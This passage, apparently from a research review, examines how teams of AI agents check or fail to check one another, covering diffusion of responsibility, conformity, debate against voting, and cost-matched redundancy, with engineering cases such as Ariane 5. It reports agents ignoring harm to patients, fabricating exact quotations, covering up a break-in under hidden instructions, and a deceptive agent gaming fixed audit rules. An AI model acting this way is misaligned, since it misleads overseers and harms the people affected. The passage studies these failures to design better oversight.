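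No published experiment seems to vary only the number of agents that hold the same evidence while keeping the total budget fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept budgets nearly equal but simultaneously changed the use of helpers, the division of documents and the lead's access. Yan and colleagues never varied the number of witnesses to the ending, which was always two, and Heng's comparison did not hold computation equal. For the company purchase, such an experiment would plant the same errors in the same documents and use 1.6 million tokens on reading in every condition. A single agent would read each pile twice in one condition, and two agents would each read it once in the other.

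## Experiments on whether agents use their ability to check

Two agents given the same contracts can check each other's work, but they may not do so. In experiments with verifiers, researchers tell an agent to check, then measure how accurately it does so. Other experiments let the agents decide whether to check, and the results show that a team with many possible checkers can check less than an agent working alone.

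### One manager and eight programmers

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

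The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between the two requirements. Their safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases their program caught.

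In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers. The programmers couldn't message one another. But all nine agents could open the shared files and run commands, so any of them could have tried the assembled program on the patient records.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, scored 59 points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model that works safely in one team may therefore not do so in another.

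### Discovery and action

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the assembled program on real data, whether any agent saw it failing patients, and what the agents did next.

Agents failed to take responsibility at two stages, discovering harm and acting on it. Many programmers finished their own module and never ran the whole program, and on average an agent discovered harm in only 27% of the sepsis teams' runs. Some agents that saw the program missing sepsis cases said that another agent should fix it, argued that it needed no fixing, or said nothing. Teams of Mythos Preview tested less, discovered harm less often and attempted fewer fixes than single agents did.

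Each programmer's behaviour was defensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' modules uninvited can also do harm. But the manager had assigned eight parts and had not assigned anyone to check the whole. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models make less effort in groups, but the agents in its experiments could not exchange messages, so its results are weaker evidence about working teams.

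### Review, group chat and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close the gap. The table shows how many more points each arrangement scored than the ordinary team on the sepsis task. The safety lead was one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing the work.

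| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +54 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +16 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +7 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +5 | +19 |

Scores cannot exceed 100, so the gain of 84 points means that ordinary teams of Mythos Preview caught at most 16% of sepsis cases on average. A group chat brought them nearly to the single agent's level but did not help Opus 4.6 teams. Only the combination of lead and document worked reliably. It also came closest to the single agent on the news task, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below it.

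Peer review did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were extra agents, the other programmers or the manager. One likely reason is that reviewers approved one module at a time, while the harm appeared only when the assembled program ran on patient data. But it was not enough to tell reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program, or to tell all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for it and should fix any problem, wherever it came from. A single lead with much the same duty was far more effective, which suggests that when everyone shares a duty, each can easily leave it to someone else.

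In the company purchase, this gives the buyer a reason to do more than have a second reader check the contracts. The buyer could make one agent responsible for making sure the final report matches the contracts, and let that agent change the report.

### How much of the gap diffusion explains

The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate behaviour. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than ordinary teams on the sepsis task. After adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. They also account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's, so the document probably worked by making programmers more cautious within their own modules.

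These percentages are weaker evidence than the scores. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in score. But the researchers only observed the testing and fixing, and something else may have produced both these and the better scores. For example, a bad program has more harm for its authors to discover. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to support each one with a quotation.

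On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis result but at best a partial explanation of the news result. All the models came from one developer, and the study judged teams by how they balanced two conflicting goals rather than by whether they caught plain mistakes.

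### Taking another agent's word

In the sepsis teams, nobody had hidden anything, but in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organizations and keep their documents and tools private. They reviewed more than 2,500 recorded runs in areas such as law, commerce and computer security, and sorted the failures into 20 kinds. No agent in any of the runs returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes redid calculations.

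In one case, agents had to report who won the 2026 World Cup final, which took place after their training. Two agents without web access each tried to connect and told the other that it had failed. One wrote that "two independent agents, two independent checks" had reached the same conclusion. They were right that neither could find the answer, but such an exchange can persuade a team to give up even when one member has access. In another run, the only agent that could reach the web tried its built-in tool twice, concluded that it had no access, and never tried the command line. The agent filing the report accepted this, and the team failed. In a different run, an agent in the same position used the command line and found the result.

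Agents also accepted reports of evidence as if they had seen the evidence. A coordinator with web access filed the World Cup result based on its colleagues' quotations, noting "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the pages. Those quotations were real, but in a different run an analyst admitted that it had presented reconstructed text as exact quotation and cited an address that its search had not returned.

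Noticing a contradiction did not always prevent a bad outcome. In one task, agents responded to a break-in at a computer network. An analyst's records showed that the attack came through one machine, but the lead agent had isolated another because it had private instructions to cover this up. The analyst objected when it learned which machine the lead had isolated, but the lead refused to change its decision. The analyst then described the right machine in its written account but entered the wrong one in the field for the machine the team had isolated. In a shopping task, an agent trying to buy eight tents noticed that the seller's claim of a shortage conflicted with a public shipping notice. The seller had 40 in stock, but the buying agent gave up and bought none.

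Agents did check when the procedure required it. Before one software release, an agent had to compare the outputs of two versions of a model. It found a large difference and rejected the release until a later version matched exactly.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless checking is built into the procedure. The evidence supports the need for required checks better than it supports that general rule. The study identifies kinds of failure but doesn't measure how often they occur, and software did much of the sorting. In many scenarios, an agent also had no way to open a source held by another organization. That limitation wouldn't apply to the buyer's agents, which all work for one company and could have access to every document.

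### When a check is worth paying for

A check is worth doing only if its result might change a decision, so checking everything is wasteful too. If the buyer will renegotiate with the largest customer regardless of what is in the cancellation clause, a second reading of that clause has no value, even if the first reader is likely to be wrong.

Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models make this judgement well in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. They wrote scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and knows the probabilities and costs, so the best choice at each step can be calculated exactly. In 74 of these scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worth the price in 42 of the 74 and not in the other 32.

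| Model | Bought a test it didn't need (of 32) | Skipped a test worth buying (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The models bought a test in 48% of the cases where they shouldn't have and skipped one in 7% of the cases where they should have bought it. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046. More than half of the 108 unneeded tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved what the model did next.

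These models seem to check too much, whereas Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents never returned to a source. This is probably because Chu and Huang listed the test and its price among the available actions, while an agent in a working team has to think of checking on its own. One of Chu and Huang's comparisons supports this explanation. In seven scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 could buy an explicit audit of a partner, and it correctly did so every time. In seven matching scenarios, it could learn about a partner by relying on that partner alone for the first job, at a slightly higher immediate cost. It chose the cheaper option every time and so didn't get the information.

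The scenarios lasted only three steps and stated every probability, unlike any real contract review. Still, the results suggest that designers should offer checks as explicit options and tell agents when to use them.

### Yielding to a majority

An agent that does check may still abandon a correct answer when others disagree. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models answer questions alone and then again after seeing answers that the researchers had written and attributed to other agents. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to the group's wrong one. SimpleQA questions require short factual answers and are not multiple choice.

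| Answers shown to the model | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of these switches are reasonable, because a model that guessed correctly has little reason to keep its answer when four others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept when one agent disagreed. Four wrong agents still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

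One correct dissenter helped, but a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made little difference. So a second reader of the contracts can protect the other agents from a shared mistake if it is right, but appointing an agent just to disagree probably won't protect them.

Telling models to stand firm also made them reject good corrections. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points, but it lowered the share of corrections they accepted when the group was right by 15.3 points. Asking models to work through the problem step by step raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often derive the answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source would help in more subjects, but they did not test this.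 In a dispute over a contract clause, for example, the agent would reread the contract.

The effect of model size is unclear. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and yielding, while *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that larger models yielded less, especially when they reasoned before answering. Both found that models yielded more on harder questions, where a second opinion would be most useful.

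### Objections that agents keep to themselves

An agent may also go along with the group in public and give a different answer in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when this prevents a team from recovering from a wrong majority. Suppose a few agents are right and the rest are wrong. Each agent in the minority states the majority's answer with probability c, and if it does, it comes to hold that answer itself with probability a. If it speaks up instead, its dissent makes others reconsider. The net rate at which this corrects them is γ (gamma). The correct minority grows if it gains more than it loses:

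(1 − c) × γ > c × a, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the team can recover only if its dissenters stay silent less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. In their own testing and on two of three outside tests, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold. Agents stayed silent less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced every dissenter to conform, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Forcing every dissenter to speak helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

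Models that reason before answering disagreed more openly, but they tended to share evidence for their own answer and hold back evidence against it. The older GPT-4o-mini more often shared the evidence the team needed but used it less well.

A private answer doesn't prove what a model represents internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal representations of four models and found that agents that gave in to the majority could still represent their original premise. The share that gave in ranged from 8% to 90%, with no clear relation to how much of the premise remained. Both studies suggest collecting each agent's verdict before the agents see one another's.

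### Team size and composition

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies what happens when agents with different evidence have to settle on one answer. Each agent sees a piece covering one sixteenth of a hidden flag, which is one of 28 national flags. Randomly chosen pairs of agents then talk, with one telling the other its guess and a reason. Pavlova and Tanaka ran this with 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o. The ranges below reflect different definitions of consensus.

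| Agents | Agreed on the right flag | Agreed on a wrong flag | Split between flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in teams of 16. The best size is uncertain, because with about 40 games per size, the decline in correct agreement at larger sizes amounts to only about five games. The change in how teams fail is much clearer. Teams of four often agreed on a wrong flag, which gives an overseer no warning. The largest teams never did, and an overseer who saw them split would have reason to look again.

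Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a simple model in which some pieces clearly indicate the true flag, some indicate a similar one, and the rest are inconclusive. If these probabilities are 29%, 16% and 55%, there is a 25% chance that nobody in a team of four has a piece that identifies the true flag. In a team of 16, that chance is under 1%, but there is a 94% chance that somebody has a misleading piece and keeps arguing for the wrong flag. Engelland (2026) reports in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* that Pavlova gave a different explanation, which is that agents in large groups mostly hear from those who already agree with them. That explanation fits the experiment less well, because the agents were paired at random.

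Teams of eight that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model when every agent could see all the guesses. Alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different errors. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually matched the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4's more often did not. Yet when the models saw none of the flag and had to combine other agents' reports, GPT-5.4 was more accurate (57% against 48%).

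Models also differed in how much they trusted strong evidence. When a piece could belong to only one flag, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the right answer despite eight contrary messages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned it.

Good evidence also helped a team more when it reached the other agents early. In one game with eight agents, three had identical, uninformative pieces of evidence. Giving a decisive piece to one of the three raised the share of right answers by 75 percentage points, because that agent's messages soon reached the rest, while giving the same piece to another raised it by only 13. A buyer who pays for a second reader of the contracts should therefore have it report before the other agents build on the first reader's conclusions.

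## Comparisons of redundancy at equal cost

A buyer who can afford a second reader of the contracts could instead pay for the first reader to think longer, for example, or to answer each question several times. To show that overlap is worth paying for, researchers have to compare a team with a good alternative use of the same money, but many have compared it with something much cheaper.

### Why one quick answer is the wrong comparison

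The usual comparison is a single pass, in which one model answers once. Suppose that five agents debate for three rounds. They write 15 answers, and in each of the last two rounds every agent also reads the other four agents' messages, which makes 40 messages in all. If the answer makes up a fifth of the tokens in a single pass and the question and instructions make up the rest, reading 40 messages costs as much as 8 more passes. The debate then costs as much as 23 single passes. *PACE* gives the general formula for K agents and T rounds, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one pass:

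equivalent single passes = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r.

In its own test of a debate this size, the measured cost was about 22 passes.

A single model often does better when it answers a question many times and takes the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency, than when it answers once. If a debate among agents also does better than a single answer, the improvement may therefore come from the discussion or just from the extra computation.

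A comparison can show whether a team has an advantage even when the budgets don't match exactly. A team that beats a baseline on an equal or smaller budget has a real advantage over that baseline. If a baseline does as well as the team on an equal or smaller budget, the team has no advantage over the best use of its budget.

### An audit of nine studies

*PACE* applied these rules to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. In 474 comparisons with baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget, the teams' accuracy was 0.042 lower on average (about four percentage points), and the teams did not beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Teams were less accurate on average in all eight studies that had such baselines. The ninth study compared systems at roughly similar cost, and the teams' accuracy was 0.020 higher.

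Studies reported a sampled baseline in 123 of the cases where a team beat a single pass. In 53 of these, the team's lead disappeared against that baseline. In most of the 53, the lead over the single pass had been small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The average deficit of 0.042 probably overstates how much worse teams perform. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and a single study supplied 140 of the 474 comparisons. Without that study, the average deficit falls to 0.029. In the 114 comparisons with a matched budget or a shared limit, the deficit was only 0.012, though 48 of those tested one model revising its own answer rather than a team. The best-controlled evidence therefore suggests that teams and single agents perform about equally well for the same money, at least on the tests these studies used.

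### Debate against voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of letting them talk. They gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a small model, then repeated this with a second model. In the averages reported by *PACE*, a single run was right on 0.670 of the questions, a vote of five on 0.747, and a two-round debate among the five on 0.715. The debate's gain of 0.045 over the single run doesn't show that discussion helped, because a vote on the debaters' answers from before the discussion scored higher and took less computation. Longer debates did worse still, averaging about 0.695 after three rounds and 0.691 after five.

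Debate's disadvantage varied. With one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, debate matched or beat voting on five of the seven sets, and voting's higher average came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics.

Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. An agent picks an answer at random in proportion to its tallies, then adds one for each answer it hears. Suppose every agent starts with tallies of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. Five answers will on average include three right and two wrong, so the tallies become 9 and 6, and the agent's belief in the right answer is still 60%. Discussion moves individual agents in both directions but doesn't change the average. If five such agents answer independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. In the model, a right answer is no more persuasive than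 a wrong one, so it doesn't cover cases where an agent points to a clause that the others can check.

*PACE* also reports its own test on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Debate was right on 56.7% and a vote of 16 separate answers on 58.1%, a difference well within chance, but the vote used 29% fewer tokens. More important for oversight, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Debate thus removed much of the disagreement that could have alerted a person to the errors.

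### When agents hold different evidence

All the agents in those tests saw the same question, but discussion can help more when agents hold different facts. *PACE* tested this with 200 hidden-profile problems, in which five agents choose among four candidates. Every agent sees four facts that favour the wrong candidate, plus two of the six facts that favour the right one.

| Method | Right answers | Tokens per problem |
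|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | none |
| Vote of five agents with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 answers with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting here, even at about the same cost. Extra votes made the results worse because each voter saw mostly misleading facts, much as extra readers made them worse on the ambiguous claims. But debate still did worse than guessing, and replacing the debaters' messages with irrelevant ones did not make it worse. All five agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of the problems. One agent with all the evidence did far better, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. The model was small and the problems were artificial, so stronger models may share facts better.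 Still, splitting evidence that one agent could easily read is a poor way to save money.

Dividing the work among agents can be worth the cost when there is much more to read. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that a vote among five answers from one model generally beat six systems that design their own teams, some of which cost ten times as much. They then created a task involving long tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and designed a team for it by hand. For each investor, one agent extracted the relevant prices and another did the calculations, and ordinary program code compared the results. With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5% against 57.0% for the vote, and cost 16% more. With the weaker GPT-4o, it gained almost nothing. *PACE* objects that the comparison was not quite fair, because only the team had program code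 to help it.

### The ledger experiment

In October 2026, Anchan and Sen reported a cleaner test of dividing a long task. A model, gpt-oss-20b, had to keep a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions cancelled a deposit or released a hold from up to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by number, so the model had to remember or look up the amount. Either a single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation, or a new agent took over after every five transactions, starting from a note that gave the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both arrangements had the same token allowance per transaction and processed the same 100 ledgers at each length.

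| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, fresh agents | Tokens written, one agent | Tokens written, fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The fresh agents did better than the single agent at every length. At 20 transactions they wrote twice as many tokens, mostly in the notes, so that comparison slightly favours them. At 100 transactions they wrote about as many tokens as the single agent and read only a tenth as many, because the single agent had to reread its whole conversation at every step.

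The single agent failed because its accuracy fell as its context filled. It got 2.7% of transactions wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. Restarting avoids this, but each handoff can lose information. If each transaction already in the context adds α to the chance of an error on the next one, and each handoff adds h, an agent that handles m transactions pays about α × m/2 + h/m for each of them. This is lowest at

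m = √(2h/α).

Anchan and Sen measured α at about 0.003 and h at 0.036, which gives just under five transactions per agent, though the uncertainty range for h includes zero. They estimated from separate runs that dividing the work becomes worthwhile at about ten transactions, but they didn't test ledgers that short. A model that performs better on long contexts would need a longer ledger before handoffs became worthwhile.

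### Better work, fewer checkers

Each fresh agent did its own transactions more reliably but couldn't tell whether the balance it had received was right. Each fee in the ledger is a percentage of the current balance, so a wrong balance makes the fee wrong even when the agent calculates it correctly. Among the fresh agents, 7% of fees were wrong in the first ten transactions and 72% after the fiftieth. When the preceding balance was correct, late agents got only 3 of 55 fees wrong. They were as good at the work as the early agents but carried forward earlier errors.

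The designer's two aims therefore conflict. Short, separate contexts improve each agent's work, but they also make each agent the only one holding its information. A single agent with the whole ledger in its context has the evidence to find an old mistake, though it would seldom find one among 36,000 tokens.

The buyer doesn't have to choose between these extremes. In the company purchase, a second reader of all the contracts would need 200,000 tokens of context and might read the last ones badly. Twenty second readers with 10,000 tokens each would have short contexts and about the same total reading cost, and each would overlap with the first reader on one part of the pile. They would still miss conflicts between contracts in different parts, so someone would have to compare their findings. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may also share fewer of the producer's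 mistakes than a producer that checks itself, but they haven't tested this.

Dividing work can also fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

### How errors spread in different structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In independent teams, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In decentralised teams, agents debate with one another. In centralised teams, a lead agent checks the others' work before combining it. Hybrid teams have a lead agent and also let the agents talk among themselves.

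| Structure | Tasks solved | Error spread in the records | Failure rate, relative to a single agent | Successes per token, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 | 63% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 | 35% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 | 32% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 | 20% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work failures of coordination cause in independent teams. It does not mean that these teams make 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by the tasks they failed, they were only 18% worse than a single agent. The teams didn't vote, so the result is not evidence against voting. It shows that several agents doing similar work provide no protection if nobody compares what they produce.

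Centralised teams had the smallest spread of errors, which fits with a lead stopping some mistakes by checking the work. They also contradicted themselves less often than single agents and left out less of what they had already established. Yet they solved no more tasks overall and, judging by the last column, used about three times as many tokens in total, although Kim and colleagues gave all structures the same reasoning budget.

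Kim and colleagues tested whether redundancy itself helps and found a small benefit that grew with the number of agents. The effect is no longer statistically significant once they correct for testing many effects. Their measure of redundancy is also ambiguous, because they define it in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents perform. Neither definition captures whether a second agent had the evidence to judge the first agent's claim.

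The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams raised the success rate by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but halved it in a planning game where each step depended on the last. Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call this a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a universal principle in the version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

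### What average accuracy leaves out

The contracts agent is right on 90% of its claims, so by the 45% rule the buyer would do better without a second reader. But that rule, like nearly all the results above, concerns average accuracy, which counts a misspelt name and a missed cancellation clause as one error each. A team that is four points less accurate could still be the better choice if it catches the errors that would ruin the deal.

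Such tests are likely to miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test with 250 questions has about a 2% chance of including it, and a test would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance. None of these comparisons included an agent that was set up to lie, either. They can show which arrangement usually gives better answers for the same money, but they provide very little evidence about which one is safer against severe or deliberate errors.

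### When a second reader pays

The buyer therefore needs a rule that counts losses as well as errors. A second reader is worth hiring if

errors exposed × loss avoided per error > cost of reading + cost of settling disagreements.

In the common-shock example, the second reader exposes 54 errors and causes 108 disagreements per 1,000 claims. Suppose, for illustration, that a second reading costs $0.50 per claim and that a person charges $5 to settle a disagreement and is always right. Reading then costs $500 and settling costs $540, a total of $1,040, or about $19 per exposed error. The second reader saves the buyer money if an uncaught error costs more than that on average. For many claims in a company purchase, an uncaught error would cost far more.

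More than half of the expense comes from settling disagreements, and only half of the disagreements involve an error by the first reader. A second reader with independent errors would lower the threshold only to about $16, because it would expose 90 errors instead of 54 but also cause 180 disagreements. How accurately the person settles disagreements matters more. If the person is right nine times out of ten, the check removes 43 errors and the threshold rises to $24. If the person does no better than a coin toss, the check removes no errors and is not worthwhile at any price.

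The 46 joint errors remain in any case. Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, the accuracy of a system that picks one of its members' answers can't exceed one minus the rate at which all members are wrong together. For the two readers, the limit is 95.4%. As with voting, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine this limit, so it must be measured directly for a team of three or more.

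A third reader would expose about 5 more errors and cause 54 more disagreements for another $770, or about $143 per error. Having a person check all 1,000 claims at $5 each would cost $5,000 and remove all 100 errors. This is better than using a second reader once an uncaught error costs more than about $86, so the buyer should give the whole job to a person long before a third reader would be worth the money.

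### Choosing what to check twice

The calculation changes if the buyer checks only some of the claims. The simplest way to choose them is by how much an error would cost. Suppose a mistake costs $100 on 200 of the claims and $1 on the other 800. A second reading of everything costs $1,040 and avoids losses of about $1,123, a net gain of $83. A second reading of only the 200 important claims costs $208 and avoids losses of $1,080, a net gain of $872. The gain is larger because rereading the other 800 claims would cost $832 and avoid losses of only about $43.

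The buyer can also choose by how likely an error is. In the example with ambiguous wording, agents err on 67% of the 100 ambiguous claims and on 3.7% of the 900 plain ones. At the same prices, and if the buyer can tell which claims are ambiguous, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Cost | Errors removed | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks 208 claims picked at random | $1,040 | 21 | $50 |
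| Second agent reads everything | $1,040 | 54 | $19 |
| Second agent reads only the ambiguous claims | $271 | 22 | $12 |
| Person checks the ambiguous claims, second agent reads the rest | $1,271 | 99 | $13 |

The last arrangement costs $231 more than having the second agent read everything and removes 45 more errors. It works because nearly all of the joint errors concern ambiguous wording. If the buyer recognizes only half of the ambiguous claims but sends no plain ones to the person by mistake, the arrangement still removes 77 errors for about $1,156.

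How full an agent's context was can also guide the choice of which work to check. A checker that catches 54% of errors would find between one and two errors per 100 of the ledger agent's early transactions, and about 38 per 100 of those it processed with more than 36,000 tokens in context.

A deceptive agent could exploit any fixed rule for choosing which claims to check, for example by wording its false claims plainly. Checking a random sample makes this riskier for the agent. If it hides ten false claims among the 900 plainly worded ones and a person checks 90 of these at random, for $450, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 65%.

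## Observation of working systems

Organizations that run a system for years sometimes encounter faults too rare to appear in short tests. When they investigate, they record whether a second unit, person or model detected a problem. Most of the well-documented cases predate AI agents, and people or ordinary programs did the checking.

### A backup with the same mistake

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over if the active one failed.

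During the flight, a number related to horizontal velocity grew too large for the software to convert into a shorter format. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket disintegrated.

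Neither unit was broken. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, which makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare can take over. Here the spare had the same fault. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, gives the same limit as the common-shock model: a system fails at least as often as something disables every copy, however many copies it has.

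The project's engineers also failed to connect two facts. They had taken the software from Ariane 4, where the faulty calculation allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that the values could not grow too large. This reasoning was correct for the horizontal-velocity variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

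The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the units' documents did not state the software's limits, so a reader of only one set of documents could not have seen the conflict. The source code contained no explanation of why the three variables were unprotected, which hid the assumption from outside reviewers. In the main system simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models. The Inquiry Board found that including the real units was feasible and could have exposed the fault. It also recommended bringing in outside reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that the checks had been done.

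In 2014, a hidden software fault shut down a main server at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. The backup ran the same software and shut down too. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

### Different computers in one aircraft

The Airbus A320 has two kinds of computer that can move its main control surfaces, built by different manufacturers around different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors them, and separate teams wrote the two channels' programs. If the channels disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over.

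This arrangement might not have saved Ariane 5. A second team might have protected the conversion or written the calculation differently, so that its unit kept working. But both teams would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the rocket's trajectory and required the unit to shut down after an error.

The flight computers on Boeing's 777 differ in a more limited way. Each of the three main computers has three different processors, but the programs come from the same source code. Boeing had planned to have separate teams write different programs. Jim McWha, who led the work on the aircraft's flight controls, explained that the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that even with a single program, the final version of the main flight-control software arrived 11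 months late.

Different processors protect the 777 against a fault in one type of chip, but an unprotected conversion in the source code would be present in all nine processors. A buyer who ran the same language model on two companies' servers would be similarly protected if one company's servers failed, but not if the model misread a clause.

Different computers also have to catch a fault before it does harm. Learmount's *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* describes a JetBlue A320 that suddenly lost height on 30 October 2025, injuring several passengers. The suspected cause is solar radiation that corrupted data in one flight-control computer. The aircraft's other computers did not prevent the drop. Regulators then ordered software changes on much of the A320 family's worldwide fleet of about 11,000 aircraft. Thousands of aircraft can therefore share a weakness even when each one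 carries several different computers.

### Navigators who knew one another's jobs

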